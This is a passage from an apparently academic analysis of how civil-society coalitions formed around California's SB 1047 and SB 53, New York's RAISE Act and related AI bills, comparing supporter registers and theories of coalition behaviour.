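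Ingold and colleagues identify a young field by three signs: a new issue, few or no policies on it, and uncertainty about which level of government is responsible. By 2026, American AI policy showed only some of these signs. States had passed many AI laws, but they and Congress still disagreed about who should regulate AI.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, found a similar change in state AI policy. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and examined debates over laws enacted in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. At first neither party owned the issue, and legislators could compromise by moving an AI proposal into a less controversial policy area, which the study calls subsystem shopping. This became harder as AI became linked to topics that one party already owned, lobbying grew more coordinated, and debate moved to stronger policy tools. The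 study is about political parties rather than nonprofits, but it suggests that the early period when unlikely partners could cooperate easily was ending.

### Studies of AI policy coalitions

At least one study has applied the framework to American AI policy. *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US*, a conference paper co-written by Maya Müller-Perron, identifies two coalitions under the Biden administration. The "innovation regulationists" want minimal regulation, while the "ethical regulationists" want stricter controls. The paper compares their beliefs, resources and strategies to explain why the United States has so few binding rules. But it groups people by how much regulation they want, so it can't show a split among those who want more.

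Other researchers use discourse network analysis. As the political scientist Philip Leifeld describes it, researchers mark statements in texts such as newspapers or hearing transcripts, recording who made each one and what position they took. They then build networks that link people who agree or people who conflict. Clusters in these networks may be coalitions, though two groups can say the same thing without working together.

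*Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem* (Lemke, Trein and Varone, 2024) used the method on 6,421 German statements by politicians, interest groups, scientific experts and officials. It examined which established policy issues each speaker connected with AI, such as technology, labor or civil rights. Most speakers treated AI as a question of innovation and paid less attention to consumer protection and labor. *Agenda-setting in nascent policy subsystems* (Lemke, Trein and Varone, 2023) covers November 2017 to November 2019 and finds that priorities differed somewhat between the press, parliament and a government consultation, but grew more similar over time.

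Whether an alliance between harms-focused and safety-focused organizations looks natural or needs explaining depends on the categories researchers choose, as two American sources show. In *Game changer*, Wang (2024) analyzed congressional testimony and AI manifestos from 2023, grouping them by topic and mapping connections between their terms. Wang contrasts "pro-tech" groups with "pro-rights" groups that emphasize both human rights and safety, which makes an alliance look natural. The online project *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* instead lists the Center for AI Safety under safety and alignment, and AI Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation under ethics, bias and rights, so an alliance between them needs explaining.

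Leach coded whole statements from 21 Senate witnesses to find the ideas they shared, but did not measure who worked with whom. No published study appears to measure alliances between harms-focused and safety-focused organizations. A researcher could do so by recording each group's position on every major AI bill, coding its stated reasons, and asking which organizations it coordinated with, as Ingold and colleagues did in Switzerland.

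### Rival accounts

In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who can't agree on principles can often agree on a particular rule, which he called an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered species because nature has value in itself and another because the species might yield a medicine, but both can support the same law. In their 2021 paper *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy. They proposed that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones could cooperate on norms for publishing research that might be misused, on protecting public debate, and on finding out which policy tools work.

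If the framework is right, disagreement over policy core beliefs should gradually weaken an alliance. On Sunstein's account, it does little damage as long as nobody has to settle it. Evidence for his account would be groups that support the same rule for years for different reasons, without their views drawing closer. The brief on the EU AI Act somewhat resembled this, but it was one campaign. Such an agreement should fail when a text forces its supporters to choose between their reasons, for example when an audit law has to list what auditors will check.

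Researchers who study young fields also describe coalitions of convenience, short-lived alliances between groups whose beliefs may not match. Organizations might join one because they face the same opponent or because a partner has something they lack, such as money, members or technical expertise. If an alliance is of this kind, partners should change from bill to bill and joint work should stop once the need has passed. If the same allies stayed together for new projects, that would favor the advocacy coalition framework instead.

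The economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory gives more weight to profit. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. In Yandle's account, the moral campaigners make a rule respectable, while those who profit from it help keep it in place. The investor Marc Andreessen used the comparison in 2023 to argue that AI companies stood to gain from regulation that sincere people wanted for safety reasons. Narayanan suspected something similar about the pause letter.

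If Yandle's account fits, companies should support the versions of a rule that burden their competitors most, and stop supporting the rule once it costs them more than it brings in. The account is less informative about an alliance between two nonprofits unless the funders of one stand to profit, since both may be Baptists, who support a rule for moral reasons.

The framework can include self-interest. Policy & Politics' *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (2026) describes research by Pechmann and Hinkel that adds it as "material beliefs". They found that opposing coalitions may start to collaborate without negotiating, because old coalitions dissolve, new actors arrive or beliefs move closer together. For example, AI organizations could start to cooperate after their staff or membership changes, even if no one has changed their mind.

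A joint campaign against a serious common threat fits nearly all of these accounts, so it can't be used to tell which is correct. The organizations' later behavior is better evidence. Partners in a coalition of convenience should stop working together, while parties to an incompletely theorized agreement should keep defending the rule they agreed on but need not take up anything new together. If the organizations start drafting new bills together and their views of the problem are also close, the advocacy coalition framework best explains their alliance.

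## How California's SB 1047 divided civil society

In 2024 most state AI laws dealt with how AI systems affect the people who use them or are judged by them. Colorado had required developers and deployers to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Utah had required companies to tell consumers when they were dealing with generative AI. SB 1047 mainly concerned how companies develop models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out, and its purpose was to prevent catastrophes. Harms-focused organizations had to decide whether to work on a bill that did not address discrimination, surveillance or wages. Some supported it, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wanted most of it removed, and many registered no position.

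### What the bill would have done

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times between March and August, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024). The final text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who trained such a model further, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on the duties for it. In June 2024, the most advanced models had been trained with roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so the bill would not have covered any model then on the market.

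The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity. The definition would not have covered a hiring model that rejected every Black applicant in California.

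SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that set out tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. They could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused injury or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

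SB 1047 also set rules for companies that rent out very large computing clusters. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required the company to record the customer's identity, means of payment and internet addresses, ask what the computing was for, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's training run. The smallest cluster covered could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

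Finally, the bill proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups that could not afford the private ones.

The table compares the version the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed for its 2 April hearing, the version the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in June, and the final text.

| | March | June | August |
|---|---|---|---|
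| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same, with a $10 million minimum for further training |
| Overseer | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | The Division, under a five-member board | No Division; a nine-member board and the attorney general |
| Developer's certification | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
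| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Mandatory from 2028 | Mandatory from 2026 |
| CalCompute | State commissions consultants to create it | The same | State plans it, if the budget provides money |

The June amendments mostly made the bill stricter. The March version let a developer avoid most duties by determining, before training, that the model could not have dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist. The Senate committee replied that developers only had to determine whether they could give such an assurance, and that most developers probably couldn't. The Assembly committee removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess it.

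The August amendments generally weakened the bill. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reported that they followed suggestions from Anthropic. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid dangerous models, while the June text had required "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce one. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed developers' certifications and issued safety guidance. Legislators dropped a rule that would have made developers and cloud companies publish their prices and treat customers equally. Economic Security California Action, the sponsor concerned with inequality, had stressed that rule in its letter of support. The final text therefore kept the core of what the Center for AI Safety wanted but much less of what had attracted its economic-justice partner,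 which nevertheless remained a sponsor.

### Who had registered a position by June

The Assembly committee's analysis for its hearing on 18 June lists 39 supporters, 19 opponents, two organizations that opposed the bill unless amended, and two that would support it if amended. The table sorts the supporters by main activity. A nonprofit, research group or student group counts as safety-focused if it works mainly on catastrophic risk or on keeping AI systems under human control. Companies and investors form a separate group whatever they sell.

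| Type of supporter | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 20 | Elicit, Lionheart Ventures, White Space Marketing Group |
| Safety-focused groups | 13 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Redwood Research, The Future Society |
| Unions, community groups and other campaigners | 5 | SEIU California, Latino Community Foundation, Encode Justice |
| Universities | 1 | Chapman University |

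Some small organizations are hard to classify, but classifying them differently would not change the result much. Safety groups and businesses made up 33 of the 39 supporters. Several of the businesses have ties to safety research, so a looser rule would increase the safety side's share. Two of the five campaigners, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, co-sponsored the bill. The other three do not work mainly on AI: SEIU California, which represents service workers; the Latino Community Foundation; and Indivisible CA StateStrong, a progressive political group.

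All 21 organizations that opposed SB 1047 represented business. They included the main technology trade associations, insurers, fuel retailers and the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents traffic-barrier rental companies. No civil-rights, privacy or consumer group formally opposed the bill. EFF and Oakland Privacy, a local anti-surveillance group, came closest, registering as "support if amended".

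DAIR, the AI Now Institute, TechEquity and the American Civil Liberties Union did not appear in any column, though their absence does not mean they opposed the bill.

The lists are also unreliable. EFF wrote to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March, but the committee's analysis for the hearing a week later does not list EFF. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was among the 41 supporters listed in April but was no longer listed by June. FLI probably had not changed its mind, because it had asked for stronger auditing and the June amendments made outside audits mandatory.

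### EFF's objections

Hayley Tsukayama's letter for EFF, *S.B. 1047* (2024), is the most detailed criticism of the bill from a rights group. Tsukayama accepted that developers should assess the harm their systems might do, but she asked legislators to refocus the bill on CalCompute, which would have meant dropping the safety rules. EFF was therefore further from the sponsors than the label "support if amended" suggests.

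One of the letter's complaints was that focusing on long-term catastrophe "pulls attention away" from harms already happening. No amendment could have resolved this complaint, because the bill's purpose was to prevent catastrophe. Wiener conceded in his statement to the Senate committee that the bill would not address all of AI's harms, but called it a necessary step. The letter gave no example of a bill on present harms that SB 1047 had displaced.

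EFF's objections to the bill's definitions were stronger. The March version counted a model's "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" as a "safety incident" without explaining "sustained sequence" or "unsafe behavior". That wording was gone by June. EFF also asked who would decide which unlisted threats were of "comparable severity" to the listed ones, and by what measure. The final bill kept that category without specifying either. Wiener had defended some open-ended language, particularly about safety guidance, by arguing that the field would change. That is a reasonable argument for flexible guidance, but a weaker one for leaving the definition of harm open.

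In its letter, EFF objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety determinations turned out to be wrong. This overstated the danger, because perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false, and the March version already protected developers who reported a good-faith error within 30 days. Still, an engineer might reasonably have been nervous about swearing that a model could not do something. The August amendments replaced the sworn certification with an ordinary signed statement, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' Digital Democracy database. Legislators met this objection more fully than any of EFF's others.

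EFF also argued that developers can't control what people do with a finished model. It borrowed an example from Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, who argued that a phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link, so a model can refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. The example doesn't fit SB 1047 well, since the bill would have covered phishing only if it led to something like an attack on critical infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage. Later amendments also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and harm from other software to which the model had not materially contributed. But EFF's general point still applied after these changes, because a developer would still have had to predict what strangers might do.

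EFF objected to the checks on cloud customers on privacy grounds, because companies would hold personal information for seven years and give it to the state on request, without clear limits on who could ask. The final bill kept the seven-year retention period and the attorney general's access, but it let cloud companies avoid collecting unnecessary personal data, for example by asking a corporate customer for a company contact. Companies didn't have to do this, so the provision only partly met the objection. Wiener replied that the checks would keep malicious actors and hostile states from training dangerous models. The checks also applied only to customers buying an enormous amount of computing power, few of whom would be private individuals.

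On competition, EFF feared that only the richest companies could work out how to comply. The sponsors answered that smaller companies would not have to comply at all, and the $100 million threshold, which the March version lacked, made that answer much stronger. Google, Meta and OpenAI also all wrote letters opposing the bill, which counts against EFF's prediction because they would not be expected to oppose a bill that protected them from competitors.

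EFF and FLI agreed that private funding could compromise CalCompute. EFF wanted California to pay for the cluster in full so that it would not be beholden to the companies it was supposed to compete with. FLI warned the Senate committee that private donations would probably come from those same companies and could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, praised CalCompute despite opposing the bill, but legislators reduced the cluster to a plan.

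EFF's position on the bill that reached the governor is uncertain, so it should not be counted as a supporter or an opponent. From EFF's point of view, the August amendments improved the bill by removing the perjury clause but made it worse by cutting back CalCompute.

### Opposition from open-source developers and academics

Once a company releases an open model, anyone can download and modify it, and the company can't take those copies back. Early versions of SB 1047 seemed to require developers to be able to shut down even those copies. The Assembly committee limited the requirement to copies under the developer's own control and assured open-source developers that downloaded models would not contain a "kill switch".

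A harder problem remained. Under the June text, the original developer was responsible for a model until someone else had trained it further with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power in the main threshold. The committee's staff compared this with what was known about GPT-4. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, while OpenAI's guidance suggested that around 200,000 more could start to change how a model behaves. Someone else could therefore make a safe model dangerous with a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to shift responsibility. The staff admitted that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety under such a rule. Their remedy was to let regulators revise the threshold from 2027, which left developers of open models with a real grievance.

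Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for foundational work on image recognition, opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, Democratic members of Congress from the San Francisco Bay Area. On 27 August, in R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a group that described itself as spanning the ideological spectrum asked Newsom for a veto. It acknowledged that the amendments had been made in good faith but argued that they could not fix the bill's basic fault of regulating model development.

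Harms-focused researchers had taken the other side of that argument a year earlier, in their brief on the EU AI Act. But they were concerned with bias and private data, whereas SB 1047 dealt with weapons and cyberattacks. So a person could agree with them about when to regulate and still think the bill regulated the wrong things.

### The late supporters

More groups concerned with present harms backed the bill after the legislature passed it. In September, The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* published letters to the governor from three of them: SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, with 160,000 members; the National Organization for Women (NOW), with about 500,000 members; and Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women in California.

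Their letters linked the bill to harms it would not have addressed. SAG-AFTRA described deepfake pornography and the theft of performers' likenesses, then praised the bill's protections against cyberattacks and biological weapons. NOW argued that the dangers experts warned about would disproportionately affect vulnerable groups, including women. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold big technology companies accountable. Fund Her's founder, Valerie McGinty, compared AI with social media, which had harmed children before governments acted.

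These groups kept their own priorities. SAG-AFTRA was also backing bills on digital replicas of performers, two of which Newsom signed. Not all supporters believed in the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent. The Verge reported that the comedian Adam Conover, a SAG-AFTRA member, said in a video that much talk of a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", but that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks. This is close to what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, since Conover and the Center for AI Safety both wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but for different reasons.

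Consumer groups reasoned similarly. In August, Consumer Watchdog joked that SB 1047 was meant to prevent "Terminator 2 from coming true". After the veto, it complained in *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* that the governor had listened to "the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world". Accountable Tech (2024), which campaigns against the power of technology companies, called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech". It had already sponsored a petition for the bill that gathered more than 7,000 signatures, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

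A common opponent explains much of this late support, but some unions backed the bill earlier. A council of ironworkers' unions was on the April list and SEIU California was on the June list, before the largest companies' campaign peaked. The bill had also become famous by September, which made a letter to the governor more worthwhile. The September letters are good evidence that these organizations wanted the bill signed, but don't show that they had worked closely with its sponsors or would do so again.

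### AB 2930, the bill against algorithmic discrimination

AB 2930, a bill in the same session, addressed one of the central concerns of harms-focused organizations. It covered automated tools that make, or largely determine, important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Developers of these tools and organizations using them would have had to assess them every year, and those organizations would also have had to notify the people affected. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the Assembly privacy committee that strengthened SB 1047. Her earlier version of the bill, AB 331, had stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in 2023.

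AB 2930 reached that committee in August 2024. Byte Back's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Update* (2024) reports that EFF and the American Staffing Association, which represents employment agencies, both opposed it. On 15 August the committee limited the bill to employment, exempted state and local government, and left enforcement to the state's civil-rights agency alone. Late that month the bill was awaiting a final vote in the Senate, according to LexBlog, but the session ended on 31 August without one.

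The narrowing probably did much to hurt the bill's chances, because it left tenants, patients and borrowers with nothing to gain while employers still had a reason to fight it. EFF's opposition also suggests that the split over SB 1047 was not only about which harms matter most. EFF had complained that SB 1047 drew attention away from present harms, but then opposed this narrower bill, which addressed one of them. An organization can agree with a bill's purpose, whether preventing pandemics or preventing discrimination, and still think the text is bad.

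Business opposition and disagreement over the text are enough to explain AB 2930's failure, without assuming that SB 1047 drew attention away from it. SB 1047 did attract far more publicity and lobbying, but an earlier version of AB 2930 had already stalled in 2023, before SB 1047 existed. Bauer-Kahan's committee also handled SB 1047 while she carried AB 2930, and legislators weakened both bills in the same week of August.

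### The votes and the veto

SB 1047 passed the legislature easily. The Senate approved an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May. On 28 August the Assembly passed the amended bill with 48 votes in favor, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

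Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* reprinted the governor's message with critical commentary. Newsom objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model.

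The objection about size is partly right, since computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But it supports covering more models, and the veto left them all uncovered. Mowshowitz replied that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. The objection about use sounds like a harms-focused one, because people lose jobs or benefits to faulty systems in the settings Newsom described. AB 2930 would have regulated some of those decisions, but the legislature never passed it.

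Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024) reported that Newsom promised to work with legislators, technology experts, ethicists and academics on rules with a better empirical basis. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, welcomed the veto and said any risk framework should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should handle the issue. Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, whose advice preceded Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

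## Transparency laws as common ground

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Several groups that had registered no position on the first bill supported the second, including TechEquity's lobbying arm and the state's main labor federation. Wiener has described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

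Laws on liability or release make a coalition's members decide which risks matter most. A ban on dangerous releases has to specify which dangers count and how much danger is too much, and a liability law has to name the harms companies must pay for. SB 1047 covered only catastrophes, so it offered little to a group working on biased hiring. A disclosure law lets a company release its model and only requires it to publish what it has done about the risks. A safety researcher can then check whether the company tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons, and a consumer group can use the same document to show that the company broke a promise.

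Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* collects praise from both safety-focused and harms-focused supporters. Stuart Russell warned of catastrophes in the near future and complained that the law required less of AI companies than of sandwich shops. Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, said the country can realize AI's promise only if Americans know that AI is safe.

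Legislators still have to rank risks to some extent, because a transparency law must specify what companies disclose. Nearly everything SB 53 requires them to disclose concerns catastrophic risk.

### What SB 53 requires

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes SB 53's provisions in an analysis for its hearing on 11 September. The bill covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The bill addresses foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight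 in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

A large developer must first publish a safety framework. In it, the company has to explain how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, whether it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year.

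The company also publishes a transparency report with each new model or substantially changed version of an old one. Smaller developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

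Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The last of these matters most, because the state sets no safety standard but can enforce a company's voluntary promises. The company may still weaken a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

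SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. It revives CalCompute, the public computing cluster, though again only as a plan. The 14-member group that designs the cluster includes three labor representatives and three people from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists.

### The concessions

SB 53 started as a smaller bill on CalCompute and whistleblowers. Wiener added the transparency duties in July 2025, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The privacy committee strengthened them a week later. In early September, legislators weakened the bill to address its opponents' objections. The table compares the July text, including the committee's amendments, with the September text.

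| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Who can change which developers are covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries |
| Loss of control counts as an incident if it causes | Death, injury or damage to property | Death or injury |
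| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Legislators also excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. At least one change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which in the July text was more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

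Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which co-sponsored both bills. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit concerned with AI risk, that the sponsors had to trade away the audits but kept the bill's coverage of internal use, which industry lobbyists wanted to remove. That coverage matters more as companies hold back their strongest models, because a law covering only released models would miss them.

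### Who supported SB 53

The September register has 56 entries in support from 54 organizations, because Encode appears three times under different names. The next table sorts these organizations by the rule used earlier for SB 1047's June 2024 register. It also includes the register that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published for its 16 July hearing, because that hearing came at about the same stage as the one on SB 1047.

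| Type of supporter | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 20 (51%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Safety-focused groups | 13 (33%) | 13 (34%) | 14 (26%) |
| Unions, community groups and other campaigners | 5 (13%) | 15 (39%) | 28 (52%) |
| Universities | 1 (3%) | 2 (5%) | 2 (4%) |
| Unclear | 0 | 2 (5%) | 2 (4%) |
| Total | 39 | 38 | 54 |

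The number of safety-focused groups hardly changed, while the number of campaigners rose more than fivefold. The newcomers include TechEquity Action, the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media and The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers. Oakland Privacy, which had asked for changes to SB 1047, supported SB 53 outright. A few classifications are debatable, such as counting The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, as safety-focused, but reclassifying it as a campaigner would widen the gap.

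The June 2024 register makes the change look somewhat larger than it was, because SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women backed SB 1047 only later, in letters to the governor. SB 53 brought in many groups worried about what technology companies do to children, but far fewer whose main concern is discrimination. About a dozen of the 28 campaigners work mainly for children or young people, and three are labor organizations. The 28 do not include any national civil-rights organization, DAIR, the AI Now Institute or EFF.

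Only ten of SB 1047's 39 supporters reappear under the same or nearly the same name. They include four of the five campaigners but just three of the 20 companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor in 2024, is missing, and the Secure AI Project, a newer safety group, took its place beside Encode and Economic Security California Action. The number of opponents fell from 21 to nine, all of which had opposed SB 1047. The opponents and campaigners fit the stable lineups that advocacy coalition theory predicts, and no one switched sides, but most of the 2024 supporters didn't return.

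### Why the new supporters came

SB 53 required less, which helps explain why business opposition shrank but not why TechEquity supported it. The bill had no ban on dangerous releases, no duty to be able to shut a model down and, in the end, no audits. TechEquity wants developers to prove that their tools do no harm, so it had no reason to prefer a weaker law. It was already on the July list, as were Common Sense Media, The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, so the September concessions can't have won them over.

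SB 53 dropped SB 1047's checks on cloud customers, which EFF had opposed on privacy grounds. This removed an obstacle for a group like Oakland Privacy, and it may have mattered more than how weak SB 53 was.

Wiener had added the transparency duties only about a week before the hearing, so some supporters on the July list may have registered for the earlier bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute. That is likely true of The Signals Network, given its work. The September list is better evidence that these groups accepted the disclosure rules, though the committee warned that some might not have had time to react to the latest amendments.

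A second possibility is that the governor's experts made the idea respectable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025), which Newsom's working group published in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection under the motto "trust but verify". Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had opposed SB 1047. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, known for exposing racial and gender bias in facial recognition software, helped write the report. In passages that the committee quoted, the report compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about cancer.

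The report clearly shaped the bill, but its effect on the supporters is harder to see. In a September letter to Newsom published by Encode (2025), child-safety and privacy groups defended SB 53 almost point by point with quotations from the report. Newsom had commissioned the report, so the groups may have quoted it more to persuade him than to explain their own reasons. Opponents cited the report too. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed out that the experts had warned against choosing whom to regulate by company size, which SB 53 does through its revenue threshold.

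Opinion about AI had also shifted. Revanur conceded that the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had made people in Sacramento more anxious. That anxiety may have swayed legislators, but the child-safety groups gave a different reason. They wrote that policymakers had failed to foresee what social media would do to children, and that some of the same companies were now leading the race to build AI.

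Revanur gave most weight to organizing. Encode and its partners had recruited unions and actors for SB 1047 and built a working relationship with Wiener's office, and Revanur argued that this work helped a year later. As an advocate, Revanur has an interest in saying so, but the registers offer some support. Of the 13 campaigners that joined between July and September, 11 signed the letter to Newsom. Its first two signatories were Encode and Design It For Us, a youth group. The letter refers to incident reports going to the attorney general, a detail from the July text, so the groups had probably drafted much of the letter before the final concessions. They seem to have joined as a bloc because someone asked them to, and the narrower bill made it easy to agree.

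### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required a safety framework and incident reports, but it was tougher. It gave companies 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

MultiState (2025) predicted that Newsom's signing of SB 53 would give New York Governor Kathy Hochul political cover to sign RAISE, and that amendments, which a New York governor can request before signing a bill, might bring the two laws closer together. Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53. The agreement kept the 72-hour deadline, reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

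Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes carried the New York bill, and Encode campaigned for it. Revanur said the work in California made the job in New York easier, because governors and legislators feel safer when another state has gone first. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that also requires audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. New York's experience suggests that this consensus can also weaken a stronger bill to the level of the first one enacted.

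### What a group concerned with discrimination gets

An organization focused on biased hiring gets very little directly from SB 53. Like SB 1047, the law doesn't count biased hiring as a catastrophe, so a company can comply in full without testing for bias. The basic report on each model states its intended uses and any restrictions, which could help someone show that an employer misused the model, but most large developers already published this information.

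The child-safety groups' argument has the same gap. They wrote that if rules like SB 53's had existed when social media began, the public could have learned about its harms years earlier. But SB 53 makes companies disclose dangers of mass death and enormous damage, so a social media company under an equivalent law could have kept its research on depressed teenagers to itself. These groups were defending the principle that companies shouldn't be allowed to hide what they know, and perhaps hoping to extend it later.

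Newsom's other decisions that autumn show how narrow his support for disclosure was. In *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center describe SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers and applicants when software helped make decisions about them. The bill would also have let workers see the data behind a dismissal and barred employers from firing anyone based only on the software's output. Newsom vetoed it, calling its notice requirements "unfocused". He also vetoed a bill that would have made social media companies liable when their algorithms promoted content that violated civil-rights laws.

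SB 7 is an imperfect comparison because it also contained restrictions, but its disclosure requirements were not enough to make it acceptable. SB 53 binds a few very large companies, many of which already published safety frameworks, whereas SB 7 would have reached employers throughout California. The small number of companies affected may explain SB 53's success just as well as its focus on disclosure does.

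Harms-focused groups made gains in the same session through laws that did not depend on SB 53. Newsom signed laws on companion chatbots and deepfake pornography, and another that stops a business from escaping responsibility for harm by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. The best case that SB 53 itself helps these groups rests on Revanur's argument that the law's main benefit is to give states staff and experience in overseeing AI companies. A state office that can evaluate a safety framework could one day check a bias assessment, but only if legislators gave it that job.

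### Whether disclosure is too weak

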